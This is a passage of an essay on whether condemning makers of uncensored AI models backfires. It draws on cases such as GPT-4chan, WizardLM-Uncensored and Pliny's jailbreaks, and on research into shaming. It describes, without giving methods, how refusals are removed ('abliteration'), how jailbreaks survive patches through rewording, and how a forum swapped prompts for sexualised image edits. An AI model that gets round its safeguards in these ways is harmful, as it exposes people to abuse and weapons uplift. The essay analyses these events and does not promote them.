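On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about a model he had named GPT-4chan. He had made it by further training an open-weight model on posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racism and antisemitism. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, puts the training data at 134.5 million posts. Kilcher then used bots running the model to post more than 30,000 messages on the same board in a few days, without disclosing that they were bots. He also put the model's weights on Hugging Face but withheld the bots' code.

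Objections began the same day. KCramer asked on the model's page, in *Decision to Post*, why it had seemed a good idea to let the model post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, wrote that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, and she wanted access limited to researchers who applied for it. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face replied that he would have tried to talk Kilcher out of the experiment. But his company had decided to keep the model up, with warnings and without the usual button for trying it on the site.

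Hugging Face then hurriedly built a feature for restricting who could download a model and applied it to GPT-4chan, but soon blocked the model altogether. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, and one of its staff later said that they should perhaps have asked him to wait until the feature was ready.

The best-known condemnation came after the model was blocked. On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement, which 360 people had signed by 5 July, including Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Google, Meta and OpenAI. Liang and Reich (2022) accepted that someone could have a good reason to train a model on toxic posts, but they objected to the secret bots and wrote that Kilcher's "actions deserve censure". The critics who got the model blocked were a much smaller group who argued on Twitter and on the model's page.

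Dustin Tran, a scientist at Google Brain, also opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan, but he thought a letter against one independent researcher smelled of "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* People like him may come to sympathise with the person condemned without thinking any better of the release.

Kilcher's response combined two of the ways Adler-Nissen says states react to stigma. He challenged his critics to name one concrete harm that older models could not have caused just as easily, which is stigma rejection because it accepts that causing harm would be wrong. He also called the project a "prank" and tweeted that "AI Ethics people" were just mad that he had "Rick rolled" them, a reference to an old internet practical joke. This is closer to counter-stigmatization, and *Automated Trolling*, a paper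 on the case, takes it as a sign that he was enjoying the reaction.

He also boasted that GPT-4chan was more truthful than OpenAI's GPT-3 on a standard test. The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, pointed out that all these models scored worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test. Training a model on gibberish might therefore have raised its score even more. A rebuttal like this probably lowers someone's standing among programmers more than a statement about responsibility does, because it casts doubt on the work itself.

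By mid-June the video had 143,000 views and was the fifth most watched on Kilcher's channel. Andrey Kurenkov, who later signed the letter, concluded in The Gradient that the controversy had clearly been good for Kilcher. But the video reached 143,000 views before the letter existed, so the 360 signatures can't explain them. The earlier criticism may have sent some viewers his way, although a video about an abusive robot, from someone with an already large audience, would probably have done well anyway. Kilcher earned no advertising money from it.

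People had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before the block, which provoked some defiance. One user put a copy on another website and said in KCramer's thread that people should be allowed to have it. Another was glad to have got the model running before "the arbiters of morality pruned it". But the user who posted the copy also asked the others to keep politics out of it, which sounds more like a belief in open access than admiration for Kilcher.

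His career doesn't seem to have suffered. When the letter appeared, he was already chief technology officer of DeepJudge, which makes search software for law firms. According to Sacra, an investment research site, the company raised $10.7 million in June 2024 and another $41.2 million in November 2025, at a valuation of about $300 million before the new money. Investors either forgave the episode or never thought about it. The letter is unlikely to have helped the company raise money, because investors in legal software have no reason to value a reputation for trolling.

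Kilcher also helped lead OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that aimed to build an open alternative to ChatGPT and published a paper in 2023. His Hugging Face profile lists no second model trained on abusive posts.

For years after GPT-4chan, hardly anyone else made a model from 4chan posts. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, the developer v2ray says nobody had made a serious one "for a long time" and gives this as a reason for making two new ones. One of them is built on a model from January 2025, so the gap was at least two and a half years. v2ray left /pol/ posts out of the training data and asks people to use the models only for research.

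Even if the letter made Kilcher a hero, few of his admirers copied him. The condemnation may have put them off, but it is just as likely that the joke would not have been funny a second time, or that ChatGPT, which appeared five months after the letter, gave hobbyists more interesting things to do.

### WizardLM-7B-Uncensored

WizardLM was a family of small open-weight models from researchers at Microsoft. In May 2023 Eric Hartford, who was also working at Microsoft, published WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, a version of one of them without the refusals.

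The person who condemned it was an ordinary Hugging Face user, who had opened a complaint on the model's page by 8 May. Hugging Face lists the complaint under "Legal issue(s)". Someone then posted about it on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. The poster alleged that the complainant was threatening and harassing the model's maker, wanted the model removed and was trying to get the maker fired from Microsoft. The post ended with a statement that the maker needed the forum's support. The complainant may have described events very differently.

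The forum responded strongly. *LLM Finetuning*, a website that collects links, lists the post first among the forum's posts for the year. So something close to the honour that some people fear quickly followed from a condemnation.

It is harder to say what the members were honouring. Some of the forum's support may have been for an employee in trouble, since many people would think it unfair to get a man fired for something he did in his spare time, whatever they think of uncensored models. Lora DiCarlo won back its award by appealing to the same kind of widely shared value.

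Many members also already had a grievance. The same list includes a post accusing OpenAI of wanting a government licensing system to hold back open models, and another calling a letter from US senators to Meta "entirely inappropriate". Hahl and colleagues would expect people like these to see someone who openly breaks norms as authentic.

Hartford was also winning admirers for his work. In a message posted on the model's page on 8 May, *You're doing gods work son*, Delcos (2023) told him he was "real good, maybe even the best". Delcos did not mention the complaint.

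He carried on, and a larger version with 13 billion parameters also drew a complaint, which Hugging Face lists as "THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL".

### The grant from Andreessen Horowitz

On 30 August 2023, less than four months after the first complaint, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for a small group of open-source AI developers, including Hartford. In 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, he said the firm had paid for the computing power to finish Dolphin, his next family of models. The firm had no control over the project and asked only to decide whether he should thank it publicly when the model came out. It also planned a dinner where the recipients could meet, hoping some would think of a start-up.

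Somebody had tried to stop Hartford from publishing a model, but by the end of the year he was preparing to publish many more. He decided to spend the money on his own machines. In a blog post that Bored Reading republished, he describes building eight servers with eight processors each, partly so that he could go on to other projects after Dolphin.

That account makes this the best example of a backfire in this section, but the link between the complaint and the money is weak. *Supporting the Open Source AI Community* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023), which announced the funding, does not mention the complaint. It argues that people who improve open models often can't afford the computing power, and lists "removing censorship from LLM outputs" as one of several kinds of useful work, alongside making models run on cheap machines and studying their security. The firm also funded a popular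 and uncontroversial web interface for running models at home.

Clark (2023) offered a more political explanation in his newsletter. He thought the firm was taking a side in a culture war over whether AI is safer under central control or spread widely, and that the grants would help it pose as a friend of the "little guy". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which is on the other side of that argument, but his explanation is plausible. If Clark is right, the wider campaign against open models gave the firm a reason to spend the money, and the complaint against Hartford added little. Hartford had several popular models by August, so a funder looking for people like him would have found him anyway, though the rally on Reddit may have made him a little easier to find.

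He may also have lost his job because of the condemnation. By September, 404 Media was calling him a former Microsoft engineer, but it gave no reason for his leaving, and people often leave Microsoft for unrelated reasons.

In January 2026 Hartford wrote on his blog about how hard it is to be an independent researcher "without VC funding or corporate backing". The money he received in 2023 doesn't contradict this, because it was a grant and not an investment. A company that rents out processors was lending him some. By May he was writing a programming language, and he still introduced himself as the creator of Dolphin. His reputation seems to rest on the models he made, and hardly at all on the complaint.

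### What it cost the critics

After Oakden-Rayner criticised GPT-4chan, strangers sent her transphobic and other hateful messages. Kilcher condemned the messages. A year later, the Reddit post supporting Hartford included the complainant's username in its title.

A researcher who has seen what happened to Oakden-Rayner may leave the next release for others to criticise, like the players in Axelrod's simulation. If everybody does this, the release goes uncriticised, and a founder watching may conclude that nobody minds. Condemnation could backfire this way even if it did not raise the standing of the person condemned.

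A joint letter gives critics some protection, since it is hard to harass 360 people. But Tran found a long list of names against one man excessive, so critics who protect themselves this way are also more likely to look like a mob.

### WizardLM 2, which nobody had denounced

In April 2024 Microsoft's researchers in Beijing published WizardLM 2, a much stronger successor to the model that Hartford had altered, and withdrew it a few hours later. The team said it had "accidentally missed" a toxicity test that Microsoft required before every release. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) reports an employee's account that an internal safety board also had to approve each model first.

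Nobody outside Microsoft had condemned the release of WizardLM 2, as there had hardly been time. But several people had downloaded the model before Microsoft deleted it, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* found links to copies in several Reddit threads and in the project's own chat channel. It also corrected a rumour that the model was uncensored. The model had the usual refusals and had only missed a safety test.

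Some people may have copied WizardLM 2 to annoy Microsoft. Many of the comments on Slashdot mocked the idea of a safety test, and one asked how software could hurt anybody. But WizardLM 2 was also one of the best open-weight models of its day, and people had good reason to think they would not be able to download it later.

So people will copy a model that disappears even when they have nobody to admire or defy. The copies of GPT-4chan are poor evidence that Kilcher gained standing, because some of them would probably have appeared even if Hugging Face had removed the model over a licensing dispute instead.

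The habit of backing up models in case they are taken down has lasted. In June 2026, a user of an Nvidia developers' forum reported in the thread *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6* that Microsoft had taken down two more of its models, and urged others to back up whatever they depended on. This is ordinary prudence, much like Weidmann's preparations for a ban on abliterated models. It also suggests that critics who demand a takedown should expect more copying than critics who only denounce a release, since a denunciation leaves the file available and gives nobody a reason to rush to copy it.

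### Pliny, who was mostly praised

OpenAI released GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. By 2:30 p.m. a person using the name Pliny the Prompter had jailbroken it and posted the method on X. Pliny, who is still pseudonymous and now usually goes by Pliny the Liberator, has done the same to most of the leading models since, often within hours of their release.

In an interview with VentureBeat (2024), Pliny gave several motives for jailbreaking. One was an intense dislike of being told "I can't do something", a clear example of reactance. Pliny also enjoyed beating companies with far more money and staff, wanted people to see that safeguards do not work, and thought jailbreaks unlocked useful answers, such as medical and financial analysis.

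The model's refusal provoked Pliny. Condemnation played little part, because the companies had condemned so little. Pliny said AI developers had been "quite impressed" by the work. They had sent some warnings but had never closed an account. Pliny was also earning money from contract work, some of it testing AI systems for weaknesses.

When the interviewer raised the view that jailbreaking is dangerous, Pliny answered that finding weaknesses in public helps companies fix them before they do harm. This is again stigma rejection. Pliny weakened the defence in the same interview by saying that no company had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks, and that a supposedly fixed one would work again after a few retries or a change of wording. If so, publishing jailbreaks has helped attackers for longer than it has helped anyone fix the models.

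TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) nonetheless includes Pliny, and Marc Andreessen has reportedly given Pliny a grant. According to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a podcast interview, Pliny helps run a chat community with 40,000 members, and a smaller collective has admitted 28 people after checking their skill and integrity.

The simplest explanation for this is ability. Pliny repeatedly does something difficult in public, on the day when attention is on the new model. Hackers have long admired that, and so do AI companies and news magazines. They offered Pliny work and publicity in return for breaking their rules, which suggests that defiance can bring large rewards without any condemnation.

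Pliny has turned down some of the approval. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break a new safeguard, with up to $30,000 in prizes. According to Latent Space's notes, Pliny sat out the contest after complaining of website bugs, faulty judging and rule changes. Pliny also wanted Anthropic to publish the contest data. According to the same notes, Pliny and a colleague have refused work from large companies, and their collective is not interested in projects whose data it can't publish.

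Refusing a company's money may show independence more convincingly than being denounced by it, because refusing means giving up income, as Thornton's clubbers would have understood. But the evidence here is a podcast's promotional notes about its own guests, and Pliny had willingly mentioned the contract work a year and a half earlier. The complaints about the website may simply have been justified.

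Anthropic still held its contest and paid $55,000 to four other people. A contest like this seems to suit jailbreakers who like puzzles, but it appeals less to someone who thinks the results belong to everybody.

### Guillaume Verdon loses his pseudonym

Until December 2023, few people knew who ran the Beff Jezos account, which did more than any other to spread effective accelerationism. Forbes then identified Guillaume Verdon as the person behind it, partly by comparing recordings of his voice, and published his name against his wishes. The magazine argued that the public had a legitimate interest in knowing who was behind an influential movement, while his supporters called it doxxing.

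Three days after the article appeared, his start-up, Extropic, announced that it had raised $14.1 million to develop a new kind of computer chip. Before the end of the month, he spent nearly three hours as the guest on one of the world's most popular technology podcasts.

But raising $14 million takes longer than three days, so the investors must have decided earlier. His standing was also already high. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen had included the Beff Jezos account in a list of "patron saints" for people who believe in technology.

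The exposure may also have helped Verdon by publicly linking his online account to his chip company. He had earned his following under a false name, and a founder can't easily use such a following to attract engineers or customers while keeping his identity secret. Naming Khoroshev as LockBit's leader had the opposite effect because his associates were criminals who needed secrecy, while Verdon's were venture capitalists who liked publicity.

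Forbes's article was also a weak condemnation. It exposed a person and described his opinions, but he had not released a model that it could call reckless. The case is better evidence about the effects of publicity than about those of disgrace. The movement he founded seems to have faded since, whether or not the episode helped him.

### A company that sells altered models

By September 2026 a firm called Abliteration was renting out online access to models that don't refuse requests. One is an altered version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic had warned about this kind of modification in its report on GLM-5.3.

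This firm's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, presents it as a dull, reliable supplier, although it could easily have advertised itself as forbidden. The slogan is "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." The page is aimed at security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors. It offers them a "Policy Gateway" that lets each customer write its own rules for the model and check afterwards what its staff have done.

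The page also lists search terms that search engines can see but visitors don't, including "no filter ai", "openai refused prompt alternative" and "claude refused prompt alternative". The firm evidently hopes to attract people who want an alternative after an AI has refused their request. This fits the argument that people want these models because refusals get in their way, and doesn't suggest that the firm is looking for rebels.

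It is only a sales pitch, and doesn't show who the customers are or whether there are many of them. The safeguards it describes mostly benefit the customer. A security company can use the gateway to stop its own staff from misusing the model, but a customer with bad intentions would write permissive rules. By default the service keeps no record of what people ask, which would protect a fraudster's secrets as well as a defence contractor's.

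Condemning Abliteration would probably work differently from condemning a hobbyist. If members of Congress denounced the firm, its admirers might cheer, but the defence contractors it wants to sell to would have to explain the purchase to their own lawyers. It also depends on payment companies and powerful rented machines, as booters did. Because it seeks customers who care about respectability, critics have some influence over it that they will never have over someone who posts weights under a pseudonym.

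### The forum that Reddit banned

In December 2025, WIRED reported that users of a jailbreaking forum on Reddit had been swapping advice on how to make Google's and OpenAI's image tools alter photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis. Reddit banned the forum, which had more than 200,000 followers.

No individual gained standing from the ban, perhaps because it applied to a whole group. Members had many alternatives, including Pliny's chat community. They may have become less active overall, as r/The_Donald and r/Incels did after leaving Reddit, but nobody has published a count.

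The ban followed a story about fake sexual images of real women, which many jailbreakers also dislike, so it shouldn't be read as a judgment on jailbreaking in general. A member who wanted to pose as a martyr for free information would have had to explain that the information was for making such images.

### People who stop leave no story

The rally for Hartford is the only one of these events in which condemnation clearly raised someone's standing. Nobody knows how long that rise lasted, or whether he would have published fewer models without it. The cases are also very unrepresentative. Each is well known because somebody carried on, got rich or became famous.

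Imagine that critics condemn 40 makers of uncensored models, that 30 of them stop and that ten carry on. Journalists keep writing about half of those who carry on, because there are new models to write about. They write about only two of the 30 who stopped, since a person who no longer uploads anything isn't news. A reader would then come across seven cases, of which five, or 71%, were defiant. The true figure would be 25%. (The numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse for the critics.)

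There may also be hidden cases on the other side. Journalists are no more likely to notice a maker who becomes a hero in a private chat group of 50 people than one who gives up. However, makers who give up nearly always do so quietly, while those who enjoy being condemned have a reason to publicize it.

Large companies are easier to track after a condemnation. In November 2022 Meta put a science model called Galactica online. Researchers complained that it produced convincing nonsense, and Meta withdrew the demo after three days. Joelle Pineau, who helped to run Meta's AI research, had signed the letter condemning GPT-4chan that summer. In February 2023 Meta was more careful with its next big model, LLaMA, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Someone leaked them within about a week. That July Meta let anyone download Llama 2 and most businesses use it.

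The criticism of Galactica may have made Meta cautious with one model, though its lawyers may equally have been the reason. Either way, the leak and its wish to compete with OpenAI led Meta to drop that caution. People remember Llama 2 far better than the months of restraint before it, so a condemnation that worked for a while can later look like a failure.

Hugging Face's records would allow a fairer test because the site dates every complaint and upload. A researcher could list all the makers whose models drew a public complaint in a given month, including those now forgotten, and pair each with a maker whose model was about as popular but drew none. The researcher could then count what both groups published over the following year. Some makers who seemed to have stopped would have moved to a new name, making condemnation look more effective than it was, but the comparison would still be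 better evidence than a handful of famous makers.

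## Does it matter who does the condemning?

The critics in these cases were very different. Fellow machine-learning researchers condemned Kilcher, a stranger on Hugging Face complained about Hartford, and two competitors warned the public about Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Some political scientists think that whether condemnation works depends largely on the critic's relation to the target. Most of their evidence comes from governments that criticise one another over human rights.

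### Allies and adversaries

Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, once worked for an organisation that campaigned for women in Muslim-majority countries, and found that foreign condemnation often did more harm than good. *Backlash*, her doctoral dissertation (Terman, 2016), gives three conditions that make defiance more likely: the target has weak ties to the critic, the critic lacks credibility because of bias or inaccuracy, and the criticism denigrates the target instead of its behaviour. The first and third resemble two of Sherman's conditions for defiance among offenders.

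Terman developed the argument in a book, *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023). Governments depend on one another for trade, security and prestige. A government that ignores an ally's criticism may lose some of these, so it has a reason to give way. The ally also puts the friendship at risk by speaking up, which makes its concern about the abuse more believable. A rival risks much less, and may only want to damage the target's reputation. The target loses little by ignoring a rival, and its leaders may become more popular at home for standing up to an enemy. Terman told UChicago News that governments therefore do most of their shaming where it is least likely to help.

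Terman thinks individuals behave in the same way. In an essay for Public Seminar, she imagines a Trump supporter who gets thrown out of a restaurant for wearing a MAGA hat and then boasts about it to his friends. Some people fear that AI critics give this kind of honour to the developers they condemn. Terman argues that condemnation confers it only if it comes from the right enemy.

Terman's main evidence is the Universal Periodic Review, in which members of the United Nations review each other's human rights records. The country under review says which recommendations it accepts. Terman found that countries accept or reject criticism according to their relationship with the critic, whatever norm is at issue. However, a country can accept a recommendation without acting on it. *The shamer's dilemma* (Conley Tyler, 2026) also quotes Terman's finding that allies criticise each other "in less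 offensive, demanding, and sensationalist ways", so their success may be partly due to their politeness.

*The Geopolitics of Shaming* gives Saudi Arabia as one example of a state yielding to criticism from a friend. After American criticism over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, the Saudi government released some political prisoners. According to Aloisi's review of the book, Terman argues that more pressure from the Biden administration would have produced more reform. That may be right, but nobody can test what would have happened under more pressure.

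Uganda is her best-known example of condemnation backfiring. Western governments condemned an anti-homosexuality bill introduced in 2009, and some suspended aid. Many Ugandans came to see the bill as a test of national independence. President Museveni had apparently wanted something milder, but he signed it in 2014, and a court struck it down that year on a technicality. A Ugandan journalist quoted in another review of the book (Keen, 2025) said Museveni signed precisely because President Obama had threatened him in public.

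But the Western donors that condemned the bill were Uganda's "foreign allies", as Terman put it in an interview with CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford. She said that shaming works best when the target is a strong ally and also shares the norm. Many Ugandans didn't share this norm, so the alliance wasn't enough to make the shaming work.

In AI, sharing a norm with the critic may matter more than being on friendly terms. xAI's critics worked for rival companies, but xAI already accepted that developers should test their models, and it did publish a model card. A forum whose members think safety testing is an excuse for censorship might reject the same complaint even from its closest allies.

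### What survey experiments found

Terman also ran survey experiments in the United States. Keen reports that the respondents generally approved of international human rights criticism unless it was aimed at their own country. Criticism of the United States made them less willing to mobilise for human rights.

In a February 2016 experiment, 1,200 people in China answered an online survey about women's rights in their country. Some first read that a spokeswoman for either the United States or the African Union had criticised China's record and said that the government must improve it. Compared with reading no criticism, reading the American criticism reduced agreement that women's rights were "not good enough" by about 6.6 percentage points and willingness to sign a petition for better rights by about 7.7 points. The same criticism from the African Union made no difference.

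Survey respondents then learned that the spokeswoman blamed the government, not the Chinese people. With that addition, the American criticism no longer backfired. Critics of an uncensored model might similarly do less damage by making clear that they object to one release, not to everyone who likes open models.

Chinese officials seem to have known which critics were useful to them. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported 228 of 1,337 instances of foreign human rights pressure between 1979 and 2011. It was more likely to report pressure from the United States than from anywhere else, and it hardly ever reported criticism that described specific abuses. A developer can be just as selective by pinning a politician's insult to the top of a profile and never mentioning another programmer's test results.

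The best evidence against Terman comes from climate policy. In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, Tingley and Tomz (2022) asked 2,884 Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. They varied what the government then did. Half of the participants also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed.

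| What the US government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism turned Americans against their own government when it had done part of what it promised. The criticism made little difference when the government had kept its promise. It also made little difference when the government had done nothing, because few people approved of that anyway.

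In a later experiment with 2,878 people, Tingley and Tomz kept the cut at 5% and varied who objected. Approval fell by 13 to 19 points, with no significant difference between criticism from allies, non-allies or both. One possible reason this conflicts with Terman's findings is that the experiment didn't name the non-allies. "Many countries that were not US allies" might have made people think of Switzerland, while a statement from Beijing would probably have annoyed more of them. The subject also differed, and Americans may feel less accused by a complaint about emissions than by one about human rights.

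The table suggests that AI developers who have followed part of the norm have the most to fear from critics. Z.ai waited two weeks and then published weights with weak safeguards, and xAI ran safety tests but didn't show anyone the results. An onlooker could be persuaded either way about both companies. Someone who publishes a model with no refusals at all is more like the government that passed no laws, because anyone who would object already does.

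Tingley and Tomz also tested how the government could reply. The 22-point loss of approval shrank to 8 points when it apologised and promised to do more, but only to 16 points when it told other countries to stop meddling. Búzás and Bassan-Nygate (2024), in *Race, shaming, and international human rights*, also found that governments could recover some support by accusing their critics of racism in return. Some of the damage remained in both studies, which suggests that defiance wins over the general public less easily than it wins over a forum.

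### When the critic addresses bystanders

Bystanders may care about the critic's reputation even if they have no quarrel with the target. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, which are not firmly aligned with either the West or its adversaries. Some read that the United States had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, others read that the International Criminal Court had, and a control group read neither.

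On average, the American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia had committed war crimes and less willing to support sanctions. The court's accusation mostly had effects in the intended direction, but they were small and often indistinguishable from chance. It persuaded some people, mainly those who trusted the court and did not already think Russia was guilty.

The accusations also changed what people thought of the accusers. Trust in the United States fell after it made its accusation, while trust in the court rose. A distrusted critic can therefore become less persuasive each time it speaks. If hosting companies and investors already suspect that an AI company condemns open models to protect its sales, another warning may strengthen that suspicion. An independent testing body might be more persuasive with the same findings, as long as bystanders see it as independent.

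Many people who would be annoyed by a criticism never see it. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Who Reads Criticism Matters*, offered Chinese internet users the chance to read American criticism of their government's early response to COVID-19. Less nationalist people were more likely to choose to read it, and it had little effect on those who did. People who had not chosen it became more supportive of the government when they read it anyway. In ordinary survey experiments, everyone reads the criticism, so the results may exaggerate the backlash from a story most people would skip.

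A technical report on a company's website probably reaches mainly readers who want to know its findings, while a speech in Congress that spreads across social media also reaches people who resent it. But the target's supporters can spread the technical report too, as Reddit users did with the complaint about Hartford's model.

### Shaming that leaves a way back

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite was concerned more with what happens to people after they are shamed than with alliances. In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989) he distinguished two kinds of shaming. Reintegrative shaming expresses disapproval of an act while treating the person with respect, and ends with a gesture that accepts them back. Stigmatizing shaming treats the person as bad and leaves them an outcast. Braithwaite expected the first to reduce crime and the second to push people towards groups that approve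 of crime.

Sherman, whose theory of defiance makes a similar prediction, tested the idea in Canberra with Heather Strang and others between 1995 and 2000. The police referred offenders who had not denied responsibility, and the researchers randomly assigned them to court or a conference. At a conference, a trained police officer brought the offender together with friends, family and, in many cases, the victim. They talked about the harm and agreed on how the offender should repair it.

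Sherman, Strang and Daniel Woods reported the first results on reoffending in 2000. They compared each group's offending in the year before and the year after, and then compared the two groups:

| Offence | Effect of a conference compared with court |
|---|---|
| Violence, offenders under 30 | 38 fewer offences a year per 100 offenders |
| Drink driving, all ages | 6 more offences a year per 100 offenders |
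| Property crime with a personal victim, juveniles | No clear difference |
| Shoplifting, juveniles | No clear difference |

The theory therefore did well in one of the four trials. The small rise among drink drivers may have occurred because courts, unlike conferences, could suspend driving licences. Drink drivers had also usually been caught at roadside checks, so there was no victim at their conferences to confront them.

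In a later analysis of the property trial, Strang and Sherman found that arrests among about two dozen young Aboriginal offenders rose much more after conferences than after court. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but a police officer ran the conferences, and many Aboriginal families had good reason to distrust the police. A respectful procedure may not help much if the person running it belongs to a group the offender distrusts.

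It would be hard to hold a conference like those in Canberra for the maker of an uncensored model. The offenders there lived among the people who disapproved of what they had done, and had accepted some responsibility. A pseudonymous hobbyist may not live among critics, accept any responsibility or want forgiveness. Critics of a company can at least give it a way to make amends by asking for something specific. xAI could meet its critics' complaint by publishing the safety report they wanted, but no document would have answered a complaint that the company was simply a disgrace.

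### Why insiders have an advantage

Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, gives similar advice in *Backlash against human rights shaming* (2019), based on a review of the psychology of groups. People draw some of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they can take an attack on the group personally. Snyder concludes that shaming is least likely to misfire when it comes from inside the group, concerns a particular act, and does not condemn attitudes that most members share.

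The last condition is hard to meet. Snyder looked at the ten latest reports from Human Rights Watch, which tries to aim its criticism at officials and individual abusers. He found that all ten concerned abuses that reflected widespread public attitudes, so ordinary people could feel that the reports were about them too. Similarly, an official who calls the trade in uncensored models a "black market" may be thinking of fraudsters, but a novelist who uses such a model will feel accused.

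Snyder's most hopeful example is the campaign against foot-binding in China. Christian missionaries had opposed the practice, and Chinese nationalists then argued that it made the whole country look backward to the world. They appealed to a pride they shared with the people they criticised. An open-source developer could similarly argue that careless releases give politicians an excuse to restrict everyone's models. If an outsider made the same argument, it would sound like a threat.

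He also warns that shame tends to reach the wrong people. Boycotts of Israel, for instance, seem to hurt cosmopolitan Israelis but have little effect on committed nationalists. A general attack on open models might likewise hurt developers who already worry about misuse, but not the most defiant ones. If the worried developers then withdraw from the argument, the community loses the members others might have listened to.

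### When the critics sell a competing product

Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3 found that the model's safeguards were weak and that removing its refusals did little harm to its abilities. Anthropic makes its money from closed models, as does OpenAI, whose president had also warned about GLM-5.3. Customers can avoid paying for those closed models by using GLM-5.3 instead.

Wright (2026), in the Gizmodo article *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, accepted that the findings were bad news but interpreted fears about open-weight models as at least as much about winning the AI race at home. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in Imperial College London's student newspaper, reported critics' warning that limiting Chinese companies' market share could also wipe out small and open models and leave a few companies too big to fail.

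Defenders of open weights also have commercial interests. In July, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, published an open letter supporting open weights after reports that the Trump administration was considering banning domestic use of Chinese open models. Meta, Hugging Face and Microsoft endorsed the letter, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models on their own machines, and Hugging Face's business is hosting open models.

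Under Terman's theory, we would expect Z.ai to have dismissed Anthropic's report, because Anthropic is a competitor from a rival country. But readers don't have to take Anthropic's word for its findings, since anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3, remove the refusals and repeat the tests. A government accused of torture can keep investigators out of its prisons, but a company that has published its model's weights can't keep outsiders from testing the model. Distrust of the critic should therefore matter less for claims about how an open model behaves than for predictions about the harm it will do, which outsiders can't check as easily.

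Outside researchers at the security firm Mindgard reported that two Kimi models from Moonshot, another Chinese developer, could be prompted to give instructions for biological weapons and help plan assassinations. Wright notes that Moonshot opened an internal investigation. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it too benefits from alarm about AI, but it doesn't sell a chatbot that could attract Kimi's customers. An investigation is a small concession, and Moonshot might have opened one regardless of who complained.

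Friendly critics sometimes succeed very quickly, as they did over Claude Fable 5's hidden limits. Terman would predict Anthropic's prompt apology, since some of the complaints came from safety experts who usually side with the company. But critics without that loyalty also complained, and Anthropic probably gave up little by making the limits visible.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation and the backlash

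On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a personal essay critical of the AI safety community, he left two months before his shares in the company became his to keep. His post drew more than 100 million views within a day.

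Coxon met most of the conditions for a credible critic. He was an insider, and speaking out cost him money. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him within hours, and more than two dozen members of Congress called for action. Elon Musk called it a psy-op. (Musk also endorsed developing ways to pace AI development that month, so he doesn't fit neatly into either camp.)

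A campaign against AI safety advocates followed. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), an article in the newsletter Model Republic, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from Twitter, now X. It sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much AI safety research.) The attacks had long existed, but posts of each kind rose sharply immediately after Coxon resigned.

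Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the industry-affiliated political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work and had paid for Hartford's computing power three years earlier. Johnston also found prominent critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss talk of catastrophe as marketing.

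Johnston has a stake in the matter, because he founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, and the backlash was aimed at people like him. He acknowledges that well-funded groups are also promoting the message about AI risk. He chose accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so his data can show which were the loudest but not what share of all the hostility they produced. A jump after 8 September would also be expected even without coordination, since everybody was suddenly arguing about the same post.

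Still, the anger can be sincere even when industry money is involved. A political group may be reposting someone who already disliked AI safety advocates for their own reasons.

### Rebels with friends in the White House

On 16 September an account linked to the Pentagon posted a picture of Donald Trump with his fist raised. Mathur gives the caption as "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Johnston reports that a Pentagon account called for "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that the White House reposted the message. Around the same time, Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax.

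The government has also mocked AI safety, which complicates the idea that condemned developers are defying the mainstream. The clubbers Thornton studied lost interest in a record once the tabloids liked it. If standing depends on official disapproval, mocking AI safety should have lost some of its glamour when the government began doing it. The commenter who thought effective accelerationism would fade once it had won made much the same prediction.

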